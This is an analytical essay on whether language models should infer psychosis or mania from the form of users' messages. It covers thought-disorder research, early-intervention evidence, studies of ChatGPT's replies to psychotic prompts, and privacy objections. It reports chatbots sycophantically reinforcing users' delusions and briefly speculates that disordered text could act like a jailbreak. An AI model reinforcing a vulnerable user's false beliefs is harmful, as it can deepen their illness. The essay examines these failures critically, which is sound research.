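# Should language models infer users' mental states from the form of their speech?

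## Form and content of speech in psychiatry

Psychiatrists listen to how a person talks as well as to what the person says. Speech that is hard to follow can be a sign of psychosis, in which someone loses touch with reality, or of mania, a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood. Psychiatrists call this sign formal thought disorder, or thought disorder for short. It is a disturbance in the organisation of thinking, which clinicians judge from disorganised or impoverished speech. People now type long, unguarded messages to chatbots, and some are also hard to follow. Deciding what a chatbot should infer from them first requires understanding what thought disorder is.

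In the first of two invented messages, a user writes: "I meant to ring the dentist, the stairs are cold in the morning, my aunt had a piano, so that's why the bus and which one do I ask for." None of the statements is false or unusual, but it is unclear how they connect or what the user wants. In the second, another user writes: "Since March my neighbours have been relaying my thoughts to a local radio station. I have logged the broadcasts and would like help turning the log into a table." The grammar is fine and the request is clear, but if the user is sincere, the message reports a delusion, a firmly held false belief that resists evidence and that the person's culture does not share.

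The dentist message is odd in its form, meaning how the writer constructs and connects utterances, while the radio message is odd only in its content, meaning what the writer claims. Clinical rating scales treat the two separately. *Scale for the Assessment of Positive Symptoms* (Andreasen, 1984) classes delusions as an abnormality in the content of thought and gives formal thought disorder its own chapter. As Cavelti, Kircher and colleagues explain in *Is formal thought disorder in schizophrenia related to structural and functional aberrations*, "formal" marks a problem in the process of thinking rather than in its content. The word does not refer to politeness or logic here.

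Form and content cannot always be separated cleanly. Andreasen told raters to count illogical reasoning within a delusional system under delusions, and not to count it again under form. Delusions can also affect the form of an answer. In 1938 the American psychiatrist Norman Cameron asked patients with schizophrenia to finish sentences such as "A fish can live in water because". One woman, who believed that her back was being broken, began sensibly with learning to swim, then brought in gods and broken backs until the two themes were mixed within single phrases. Still, most cases are clear enough for the distinction to be useful.

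### From loosened associations to "disorganized speech"

The distinction between form and content is older than the diagnosis of schizophrenia. *Formal Thought Disorders* (Jerónimo, Queirós and colleagues, 2018) traces it to 1867, when the German psychiatrist Wilhelm Griesinger separated "formal deviations" from false contents. In 1911 Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the word schizophrenia, made form central to the illness. He thought the connections that normally link one idea to the next had weakened, and he called this the loosening of associations.

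Bleuler's best example is a patient's letter to his mother, which McKenna and Oh reproduce in *Describing schizophrenic speech*. The writer mentions his pen, then the English firm that made it, then London, school geography, the geography teacher's black eyes, the eyes of snakes, and the blind. Each link is easy to see, and most of the statements are ordinary and probably true. But Bleuler found no purpose in the letter. The mother would learn nothing from it about how her son is, or anything else she might want to know.

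Bleuler also assumed that odd speech reveals odd thought, and later readers objected. The linguists Rochester and Martin complained in 1979 that the idea was circular. When they looked up "loosening of associations" in a textbook, they found a description of haphazard, illogical and confused thinking, which is just another description of thought disorder.

In the same year, the American psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen tried to describe abnormal speech with less theory. In *Thought, Language, and Communication Disorders*, Andreasen (1979) defined the range of abnormal speech found in patients, whatever their diagnosis, and found that raters applied most of the definitions reliably to both taped and live interviews. These definitions became the Scale for the Assessment of Thought, Language and Communication, which has 18 subtypes. Andreasen sorted the subtypes into three groups, and under this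 scheme, the most influential modern one, much of "thought disorder" is not direct evidence about thought. As Jerónimo and colleagues list them, derailment, tangentiality and pressure of speech are failures of communication, in which the speaker does not give the listener what they need. Incoherence is a failure of language, and only poverty of thought and illogicality are disturbances of thought itself.

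The DSM, the American diagnostic manual, similarly adopted the term "disorganized speech" in its fourth edition, of 1994, because its drafters found thought disorder hard to define objectively and because clinicians infer it mainly from speech anyway. The fifth edition keeps the term. According to *The linguistics of schizophrenia*, a DSM-5 diagnosis of schizophrenia requires at least one of hallucinations, delusions and disorganized speech, alongside further criteria. The manual also describes disorganised thinking as "typically inferred from the individual's speech". *Schizophasia and Cognitive Impairment in Schizophrenia* notes that, under DSM-5, mild oddities of language are common and non-specific, so a clinician should count only those that get in the way of effective communication. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists disorganised thinking as the symptom and illustrates it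 with examples from language.

### Five kinds of disordered speech

Clinicians divide the signs into positive ones, where the person speaks fluently but communicates badly, and negative ones, where the person speaks too little. Four of the five kinds below are positive.

In *derailment*, which Andreasen also calls loose association, a speaker's ideas slip from one track onto another that is only obliquely related to it, or unrelated. Most often the slide is slow, and no single jump is severe. In Andreasen's example, an interviewer asked a patient about enjoying college, and within a few clauses the patient said "I put, um, bleach on my hair" and then talked about crying in front of a mirror.

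*Tangentiality* means answering a question obliquely or irrelevantly. Older writers used the term almost interchangeably with *derailment*, but Andreasen limited it to replies. When an interviewer asked a patient what city they were from, the patient replied in part, "apparently I came from the North somewhere", and went on to list possible Irish, Scandinavian and Welsh ancestors without naming a city.

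In *incoherence*, or word salad, the words within a clause don't combine to make sense, as in "trade in some, pop caps and, uh, tires, and tractors to group, car garages". This differs from derailment, where each clause makes sense but the connections between clauses don't. Andreasen describes incoherence as relatively rare and usually severe when it occurs. The dentist message above is mostly derailment until "so that's why the bus", where the clause itself stops making sense.

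*Pressure of speech* is talk that is too fast, too plentiful and hard to interrupt. Andreasen suggests a rough threshold of 150 words a minute. For example, a speaker asked whether they have had breakfast might answer, "Eggs, yes, and I've redesigned the kitchen, everyone's kitchen, I'm ringing the council, they open at nine, no, listen." Much of the sign is lost in writing, because raters also consider how loud the speech is and what happens when someone tries to interrupt.

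*Poverty of speech* is the negative kind. The speaker answers "Fine" when asked about the week and "Nothing" when asked what happened in it, and volunteers no more. Emil Kraepelin, Bleuler's contemporary, wrote of patients who become "monosyllabic, sparing of their words". A similar disturbance is *poverty of content*, in which the speaker says a normal amount but conveys little information. McKenna and Oh quote a man who said of life in hospital that it was not quite the same as working, then that it was very much the same, but not exactly.

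### Who shows it

Andreasen (1979), in the second part of *Thought, Language, and Communication Disorders*, compared 113 patients with mania, depression or schizophrenia and found that loose associations were frequent in mania as well as schizophrenia. This contradicted Bleuler's view that they were fundamental to schizophrenia, and it made them of little use for telling the two disorders apart. She recommended that clinicians name the specific subtype rather than refer to "thought disorder" as if it were one thing.

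In a later study, *Thought, Language, and Communication in Schizophrenia*, Andreasen and Grove (1986) rated 94 healthy volunteers as well as 100 patients: 25 with mania, 25 with schizoaffective disorder (which combines psychotic symptoms with disturbances of mood), and 25 each with the disorganised and paranoid types of schizophrenia. The manic patients had a substantial amount of thought disorder, and even the volunteers had a modest amount. The diagnoses were easier to tell apart six months later than at the first interview, because most kinds of thought disorder had cleared in the manic patients but persisted in those with schizophrenia.

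The two illnesses may differ in finer ways. *A Comparative Study of Manic vs Schizophrenic Speech Disorganization* (Hoffman, Stopek and Andreasen, 1986) analysed the coherence of speech samples and concluded that manic speakers jump from one coherent structure to another, while speakers with schizophrenia have trouble building a structure at all. *Differences in single positive formal thought disorder symptoms* (Kircher, Stein and Nagels, 2021) compared 16 acutely ill patients with schizophrenia and 16 with mania. Average derailment scores did not differ significantly (1.81 in schizophrenia and 2.19 in mania), but poverty of content scores did (1.44 and 0.13). The study was small and matched the groups on their total score for positive thought disorder, so some of the similarity comes from the design. But it cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that also found about the same overall severity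 of positive thought disorder in acute mania and acute schizophrenia.

Cavelti and colleagues report formal thought disorder in 50 to 80 percent of people with schizophrenia, 60 percent with schizoaffective disorder, 53 percent with depression and 6 percent of healthy controls, with mixed results for mania. Stein, Gudjons and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic types of formal thought disorder and their association with gray matter*, give a range of 36 to 53 percent for depression. But when they grouped 1,032 German patients, 800 of them with depression, by the pattern of their symptoms, 71 percent were in a group with minimal thought disorder and about 6 percent were in the severe group.

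The rates vary widely with the definition. For bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania occurs, *Comorbid Schizophrenia and Psychotic Symptoms in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* pools eight studies into a lifetime rate of about 30 percent, but their results differ widely and the confidence interval runs from 15 to 47 percent. *The diagnostic implications of formal thought disorder in mania and schizophrenia* (1989) used a narrow list of signs and found them in only 9 of 111 manic patients. Rates vary even within psychosis. *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* (Ehlen, Montag and colleagues, 2023) cites a rate of 55 percent in one study of the early stages of psychotic disorders and 19 percent in another of first-episode schizophrenia.

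One problem is that rating scales for formal thought disorder do not agree on what they measure. In *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*, Voppel, Ciampelli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn the definitions of 103 relevant items from seven scales into vectors, then compared their meanings. They report that scales define the same term differently and also use different terms for the same thing. For example, "poverty of thought" refers to a small quantity of speech on Andreasen's scale, the patient's own experience on another, and a failure to keep a conversation going on a third. The scales are still partly consistent, since the definitions fell into four sensible clusters, and six experts who sorted the items without seeing the results agreed with the clusters moderately well.

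In *What is being measured by formal thought disorder scales?*, Sreeraj, Voppel and colleagues (2026) mapped 207 items from 15 scales by hand onto 56 distinct phenomena. No phenomenon appeared in every scale. The average overlap between two scales, calculated as the number of phenomena both cover divided by the number at least one covers, was 0.24, where 1 would mean identical coverage. Tangentiality on Andreasen's scale corresponded more closely to an item called "crosstalk" on another scale than to that scale's own tangentiality item. Two studies that both report "thought disorder" may therefore have measured different things, and so may two programs trained on their ratings.

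### Four steps from description to action

Much of the argument about chatbots runs together four steps which need different evidence.

*Describing* comes first. Calling the dentist message hard to follow is a claim about the text and its reader. Other readers can check that claim and accept it without taking any view of the writer's mind.

*Inferring a symptom* means claiming that the organisation of the writer's thinking or language is disturbed. Clinicians need a good deal of evidence before they make that claim. Andreasen instructs interviewers to let the person talk for five to ten minutes on a neutral subject, insist on clarification when ideas seem vague, and try both simple and complicated questions. The severity ratings are designed for an interview of about 45 minutes. Raters must not count regional or ethnic idiom as incoherence, and they must rule out a past stroke when speech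 resembles aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Thought Disorder* likewise reserves the term for cases where medical and surgical causes have been ruled out. A single typed message comes with no such interview or checks. The dentist message, for example, might have come from a dictation program that dropped half the words.

*Inferring a disorder* goes further, from the symptom to an illness such as schizophrenia or mania. As the figures above show, the same symptom occurs in several diagnoses and in some healthy people, so it does not establish a disorder by itself. In an early test, *The significance of thought disorder in diagnostic evaluations*, Andreasen, Tsuang and Canter (1974) found that 42 clinicians could not tell psychotic from non-psychotic people from writing samples and interpretations of proverbs alone.

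*Acting* ranges from asking a clarifying question to suggesting that the user see a doctor or alerting someone else. Whether to act depends on how likely an inference is to be true and on the harm a mistake would do, either by overlooking an unwell user or by treating a well user as ill. Some actions do not require the other steps. A model can ask the writer of the dentist message which bus they mean after noticing only that the message is unclear, but it would need to complete all the other steps before telling them that they may be having a psychotic episode.

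Accuracy figures, including those for automated speech-scoring software, also apply to a particular step, such as inferring a symptom or inferring a diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. A program that infers a symptom well, by reproducing a clinician's rating of derailment, could still have poor sensitivity and specificity for schizophrenia.

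Views differ on whether a conversational model should treat incoherence or loose association in a user's messages as evidence that the user may have a mental disorder. Some people would say it should, because disorganised speech is a warning sign and a model that ignores it may fail someone who is falling ill. Others would bar this inference and have the model respond to the content of a message, whatever its form. An intermediate position would let the model notice that it cannot follow a user, and adjust its reply, without diagnosing anything.

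## The case for treating incoherence as a warning sign

The case for having a chatbot treat incoherence as evidence of a possible mental disorder can rest on four claims. Disorganised speech is a recognised symptom of serious illness. A chatbot may encounter it early, perhaps at night when no relative or doctor is there to notice. Earlier help improves outcomes. A caring reply has little downside, even if the user turns out to be well.

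Together these make an argument from duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Suppose the writer of the dentist message sends forty more over two weeks, each harder to follow than the last, and the chatbot answers every one with a cheerful guess about appointments. Most people would expect a night librarian who saw a regular visitor decline like that to say something. A chatbot company arguably has more reason to act, because its product may be making the user worse. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots which agree too readily can strengthen a vulnerable user's unfounded beliefs, which the user then feeds back into the conversation. In the paper's 300 simulated conversations, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user whose level of paranoia varied and another played the chatbot, and each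 side's paranoia raised the other's. The result is evidence about how the model behaves, but it only hints at what happens to users because no people took part.

### Disorganised speech before a first episode

The diagnostic manuals count disorganised speech as a symptom, and clinicians also look for mild forms of it in people who have never had a full psychotic episode. They use the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes (SIPS), which covers five positive symptoms. *Investigating the attenuated psychosis syndrome in youth with autism spectrum disorder* lists them as unusual thought content, suspiciousness, grandiosity, perceptual abnormalities and disorganised communication. The interviewer scores each from 0 (absent) to 6 (severe or extreme), and scores of 3 to 5 indicate an "attenuated" syndrome, which falls short of psychosis.

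So the claim holds, including for the early stage that matters most to this argument. But it describes how illness affects speech, and a chatbot would have to infer illness from speech. Even if psychosis disorganises the speech of most people who have it, most disorganised messages could still come from people who are tired, drunk or typing on a bus.

### What a chatbot might see first

Others usually have plenty of time to notice psychosis before a person is first hospitalized. In *Lead-Time Bias Confounds Association Between Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Illness Course*, Jonas and colleagues (2020) studied 287 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder in Suffolk County, New York. Half of them went at least 346 days between their first psychotic symptom and their first psychiatric admission.

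Some people in this position do seem to turn to a computer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites evidence that people in the early stages of a first episode often search online for things related to their delusional perceptions, and notes that chatbots can take over the search engine's role. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers searched the health records of a large American medical provider for cases in which chatbot use had worsened a patient's psychosis. Such cases were most common among patients in their first episode. The records come from one site and contain only what clinicians thought to ask about and write down, so the true pattern could differ.

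This is decent evidence that people talk to chatbots while they are becoming ill, but much weaker evidence that the form of their messages has changed by then. The search queries, for instance, stood out for their content. I expect the same is true of many early chatbot conversations, but nobody seems to have checked.

*Predicting risk of psychosis in primary care* reports that general practitioners feel fairly confident about identifying positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, but are more likely to miss vague ones, such as low mood or a shrinking social life. Disorganised speech is a positive symptom, so doctors may already notice it, and a chatbot that watched for it would mainly help the possibly large number of people who never see a doctor. Supporters also count the chatbot's availability all night as an advantage, but the scoping review lists constant availability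 as a possible cause of lost sleep, which is itself a risk factor for psychosis.

### Does earlier help improve outcomes?

The duration of untreated psychosis is the time between the first psychotic symptoms and the start of treatment. Osugo and Howes (2026), in *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis*, summarise an umbrella review (a review of existing meta-analyses) covering 129 observational studies and more than 25,000 people. At long-term follow-up, people with a longer duration of untreated psychosis had more severe symptoms, a lower chance of remission, poorer functioning and a worse quality of life. Osugo and Howes add that researchers still debate whether the delay causes any of these outcomes.

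Jonas and colleagues set out to separate three explanations for why people whose psychosis is treated late fare worse. Untreated psychosis might do lasting damage to the brain or to a person's life, as when a student drops out of college and never catches up with friends. Some people might instead have a more severe illness that develops slowly, so that they both reach treatment late and fare badly afterwards. Or the link might be lead-time bias, an artefact of when researchers start measuring.

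An invented case illustrates lead-time bias. Ana and Ben fall ill on the same day and decline at the same rate, but Ana enters hospital after two months and Ben after two years. Ben is far worse on admission than Ana was, so comparing them at that point makes the delay look harmful. Yet three years after they fell ill, they are in the same state.

The Suffolk County data fit this pattern. Jonas and colleagues had 2,137 ratings of how well the patients functioned, running from childhood to 20 years after admission. A longer delay predicted worse functioning when they measured time from first admission, but not when they measured it from the first psychotic symptom (p = 0.79). Patients with short delays declined too, but mostly after admission. However, the sample included only people who had been admitted to hospital, so it misses anyone who avoided admission because they got help early. Jonas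 and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that early intervention does not work.

A better test is to shorten the delay deliberately and measure the effect. Researchers in Norway and Denmark did this in the Treatment and Intervention in Psychosis (TIPS) study. In one Norwegian county, they combined public information campaigns about psychosis with easy access to care, and the median delay there fell from 26 weeks to 5. In two comparison areas, which kept their usual methods of detection, it was 16 weeks. Patients in all the areas then received treatment under the same two-year protocol.

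*Long-Term Follow-Up of the TIPS Early Detection in Psychosis Study* reports ten-year results for 174 of the original 281 patients. In the early-detection area, 30.7 percent had recovered, compared with 15.1 percent in the comparison areas. Recovery required both remission of symptoms and adequate functioning, and almost all of the difference came from functioning. Remission rates were close (52.5 and 47.9 percent), but 27.7 percent of the early-detection patients had full-time jobs, compared with 11.0 percent of the others. More of the severely ill patients had dropped out in the comparison areas, which should have made results there look better than they were.

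That is encouraging, but the percentages represent 31 people and 11 people, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. Patients in the early-detection area were about five years younger on average when they entered the study and had milder symptoms. The final statistical model did not include age as a predictor of recovery, but with so few recovered patients, the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

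*Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis* (Salazar de Pablo, Guinart and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of research, with 33 intervention studies and 9,093 people. It separates early detection, such as awareness campaigns and workshops for teachers and doctors, from early intervention, in which a specialist team treats people soon after a first episode. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

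The detection programmes shortened untreated psychosis only slightly (*g* = 0.17). The patients they reached were functioning somewhat better when they entered care (0.28) but did not differ reliably from controls on any of the other seven measures, including symptoms, admissions and employment. Early intervention did more, improving quality of life (0.60), employment (0.43) and relapse rates (0.36), although it had no significant effect on positive symptoms or remission.

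These figures may slightly understate the value of detection, because a good campaign also finds people who have been ill for years and would otherwise never have come forward, and each of them raises the average delay. Even so, most of the benefit that Salazar de Pablo and colleagues could measure came from the treatment team, and a chatbot that notices disorganised speech provides detection at most. Telling a user to see someone changes little if the waiting list is eight months long. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Predicting risk of psychosis in primary care* likewise thought their own risk-prediction tool would need to be backed by effective treatment.

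Early help still seems worth having, even if only for its short-term benefits. Osugo and Howes cite a meta-analysis of double-blind trials, with more than 28,000 participants, in which antipsychotic drugs reduced symptoms and improved quality of life in acute schizophrenia. Someone who starts an effective treatment in March instead of September will therefore probably have a better summer, whatever happens over the next ten years. However, none of these researchers tested whether a prompt from a chatbot would lead people to start treatment earlier.

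### How ChatGPT replied to psychotic prompts

There would be less to argue about if chatbots already responded well to signs of psychosis. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT does.

Shen and colleagues wrote 79 prompts that a person with psychosis might plausibly type, each based on one of the five positive symptoms in the SIPS. In their released dataset, 16 prompts reflect delusional ideas, 17 suspiciousness, 15 grandiosity, 15 hallucinations and other perceptual disturbances, and 16 disorganised communication. For each one they wrote a control prompt of similar length, sentence structure and content, without the psychotic element. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they submitted all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the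 previous paid default; and the free version that anyone could use without an account. They submitted each prompt once to each version, in a fresh session, and received 474 replies.

Two clinicians rated every reply as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). When they disagreed, Shen and colleagues rounded the midpoint down, so a 1 and a 2 became a 1. Rounding down favoured ChatGPT. Another rater checked 170 replies. The raters did not know which version had written a reply, but they saw the prompt with it, so they could presumably tell a psychotic prompt from a control in most cases.

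All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts. The table gives the odds ratios from the separate analysis of each version, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a less appropriate rating, psychotic against control prompts |
|---|---|
| Free | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

In their main analysis, which put the versions into one model, Shen and colleagues obtained odds ratios of 25.84 for the free version (12.45 to 53.66) and 8.53 for GPT-5 Auto (3.05 to 23.84). This is why some news reports give 26 and others 43. Odds ratios are also easy to misread as "times more likely". Suppose a version gave poor replies to 10 percent of control prompts. An odds ratio of 9 would then mean poor replies to 50 percent of psychotic prompts, which is five times the rate. An odds ratio of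 43 would mean about 83 percent, and both results would still be bad.

The free version's odds ratio was about three times that of GPT-5 Auto, and the difference was statistically significant. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ from each other, according to Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers. Dolan also reports the team's worry that people at risk of psychosis are more often poor, and so more likely to use the free version.

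The disorganised prompts matter most here. In an exploratory analysis, Shen and colleagues found that prompts reflecting disorganised communication or grandiosity were more likely to draw inappropriate replies than prompts reflecting delusions. Their abstract gives the direction of this difference but not its size. The finding for disorganised prompts rests on 48 replies, from 16 prompts and three versions. The released ratings are labelled by symptom type, so other researchers can calculate the effect.

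One possible explanation is that a delusional statement contains something recognisable, such as a radio station that broadcasts the writer's thoughts, while a model may process a disorganised message as a badly typed question. Another, suggested by Dohnány and colleagues, is that models may perform poorly on thought-disordered language because little of their training data resembles it. They also speculate that such language could act like a jailbreak, an input that pushes a model into behaviour its developer tried to prevent. If they are right, replies to these messages may be less safe, which gives developers a reason to monitor the form of messages even without diagnosing anybody.

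The result is less helpful on whether a chatbot *should* treat disorganised writing as a symptom. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the researchers think an appropriate response to psychosis involves recognising it, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and providing resources. They have not yet scored these components separately. A disorganised message often contains no belief to reinforce, so a poor rating for the reply probably means that ChatGPT failed to recognise a symptom or suggest help. Calling this a failure assumes that the chatbot should have read the message as a symptom. Shen and colleagues could assume this because they had written the prompts to represent psychosis, but a deployed chatbot doesn't know who wrote a message or why.

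The prompts were also single messages. Jutla thinks this may have made ChatGPT look better than it is, since many of the reported cases involved very long conversations, in which models tend to get worse. But a longer conversation could also help a model recognise disorganised speech, because the model could compare it with the user's earlier writing.

### What OpenAI changed

Two months after Shen and colleagues ran their prompts, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes "taxonomies", the company's term for detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations and the replies it wants or does not want. The mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions". More than 170 clinicians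 contributed, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared replies to challenging mental health conversations found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o (n = 677). The two results are not directly comparable, because they use different baseline models and grading methods. I would put more weight on the clinicians' result, because the first test used an automated grader applying the same taxonomy that OpenAI used to teach the model.

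Across the three areas that OpenAI studied (mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot), the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. Some disagreement is natural because OpenAI had chosen hard cases, but it limits how exact any target for the model can be.

All of these figures measure the quality of replies, not how often the model correctly spots an unwell user, let alone how often it does so from the form of the writing. In the one example that OpenAI published for delusional beliefs, the warning sign is the content of the message. The user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that no aircraft can do that, offers some calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. The user's message is frantic and a little disjointed, but without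 the stolen thoughts there would be no particular reason to think of psychosis. OpenAI does not say whether its taxonomy counts disorganised writing as a sign.

Later tests also focus on delusions. 404 Media describes a study in which researchers held conversations of up to 116 turns with several chatbots, built around the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. The study found GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini the riskiest. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cites simulation studies in which the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises. Models seem to have improved at handling delusional claims since August 2025. It is unclear whether they have improved as much with disorganised messages, which Shen and colleagues found ChatGPT handled less well to begin with.

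### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Companies also have legal reasons to look for signs of illness. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more.

Litigation of this kind is likely to push companies towards detecting more. A user who comes to harm after a model fails to notice that they are unwell can sue and use the transcript as evidence, while a well user who gets an unwanted question about their mental health will probably just be annoyed. More detection is therefore safer for companies, but it may not be better for users. This incentive also applies to any sign of distress, so it gives no special reason to rely on the form of speech when a user has said something alarming outright.

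In the same update, OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult user name someone to be notified when the user may need support. OpenAI already sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. It does not say that disorganised writing would trigger either notification.

### The price of a caring reply

The remaining argument is that a caring reply does little harm. If the chatbot writes "I'm having trouble following you, and I wanted to check that you're all right", a user who is well can say yes and move on within seconds, while one who is ill might be spared months without treatment. Because the possible benefit is so much larger than the harm, even a fairly inaccurate detector could be worth using.

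But neither Shen and colleagues nor OpenAI measured what happens to users who are well. The control prompts in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study were ordinary messages, not strange ones from healthy people, so they could not show how often a more watchful chatbot would wrongly treat a healthy person as ill. OpenAI accepts that useful detection means tolerating some false positives, but it does not report how often they occur or how the people affected reacted. A false positive may also have consequences beyond the reply when a chatbot can notify a parent or friend.

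## The case against inferring mental states from form

Opponents of this kind of inference object mainly to what it does to the user, so most of their case would stand even if a model could recognise disorganised thinking as well as an experienced psychiatrist. They make four arguments, about consent, privacy, credibility and deterrence, and a developer could answer one of them completely without answering the others.

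### The user did not ask for an assessment

A man might paste in notes for his father's eulogy, half of them typed at four in the morning, and ask a chatbot to put them in order. If the chatbot also considers whether his jumps from the allotment to the navy to a broken kettle suggest psychosis, it is doing something he did not ask for and does not know about.

Psychiatrists have a rule against something similar. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* polled psychiatrists on whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office, and published the verdicts of many who had never met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which lets psychiatrists give a professional opinion on a public figure only after examining the person and getting proper authorisation.

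The comparison is imperfect, since the rule restricts public statements and a chatbot would be talking privately to the person concerned. The rule also combines two objections, that the psychiatrist lacks evidence and lacks permission. A better detector would weaken the objection about evidence, but the chatbot would still need the user's permission.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues that a one-time agreement to the terms of service, which companies might cite as permission, is not enough, because users cannot reasonably expect a chat about poor sleep or stress at work to expose their psychiatric history or medication. Inference from form makes this problem worse, because people mostly choose what they tell a chatbot but have much less control over how well their sentences connect, and few would think of that as disclosing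 anything.

A more serious objection to requiring consent is that people who are becoming psychotic often do not realise they are ill, so they will not ask for an assessment. The requirement would then exclude the users whom the duty-of-care argument is meant to protect. This objection is persuasive when someone is in danger, but much less so for the man with the eulogy, and a chatbot cannot tell the two cases apart from disjointed notes alone.

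Asking users in advance would avoid some of the difficulty. A person who has had manic episodes might gladly turn on a setting that tells them if their writing stops making sense, much as some patients write down, while well, how they want others to treat them if they relapse. That would settle consent for the people who chose it, but it would not help someone having a first episode.

### Creating health data

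When a system writes "possible psychosis" in a log or a memory file, the company holds health information about the user, even if the user has never mentioned an illness. A hacker could steal that information, a court could demand it, and the company could use it to choose advertisements. If the inference is wrong, the user also has a false medical record that they do not know exists.

Companies already make inferences of this general kind. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, along with its chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 560,000 such people a week. OpenAI need not have labelled 560,000 accounts, because a company can estimate a rate from a sample without recording anything about individuals.

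Users may mind less than privacy advocates expect. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that read people's exported ChatGPT histories and showed them what a model could infer about them. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal.

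Some participants reacted much more strongly than the average suggests, however. Fourteen of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with the 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for the 82 inferences rated lowest on both counts. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." Inferring psychosis from the way someone links sentences would probably be at least as intrusive and more surprising.

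Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but they thought 23 of those were not worth the system knowing. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

Volunteers' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside services used it to act on the person's behalf. These results come from 18 volunteers who were unusually familiar with AI, and the study was not about psychosis, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern still suggests that the privacy argument is strongest against storing an inference or sharing it. A chatbot does little harm to privacy if it asks the writer of the dentist message which bus they mean and stores no conclusion about them.

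### Words that count for less

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. People whom others regard as mentally ill are clearly at risk of this.

A woman might write to a chatbot in a chaotic, unpunctuated rush, saying that her landlord has been coming into the flat at night and her papers have moved, and asking what to do. She may be having delusions, or her account may be true. If it is true, she needs to know her rights as a tenant, but a model that has taken her prose as a sign of illness is more likely to suggest that she talk to someone she trusts. If she objects, the model may take her objection as another symptom.

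Research on psychiatric labels gives this worry some support. In *A Patient by Any Other Name* (1974), Langer and Abelson showed clinicians the same recorded interview with a man, but told some he was a job applicant and others he was a patient. Clinicians with psychodynamic training judged the man to be more disturbed when he was called a patient. Behaviour therapists were much less affected. So a label can change how even experts interpret the same speech, though the size of the effect depends on their training.

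The effect also varies among the public. In *The Social Rejection of Former Mental Patients* (1987), Link and colleagues gave people descriptions of a man and varied whether he had been in a mental hospital. This label made little difference on average, but people who believed that mental patients are dangerous wanted more distance from the man when he was labeled. Both experiments are decades old and tested humans. A developer could easily run a version on a chatbot by adding "user may be psychotic" to its stored notes and then asking the landlord question.

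A person's messages can also be a poor substitute for their own account. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave ten language models access to about 2.41 million private Instagram messages from 80 adolescents' accounts. The models had to predict how each adolescent had answered questionnaires about their social lives and online experiences. They did better on things that show up in messages, such as bullying or discrimination, than on how the adolescents felt about their experiences. They often treated kind messages from friends as proof that an adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise.

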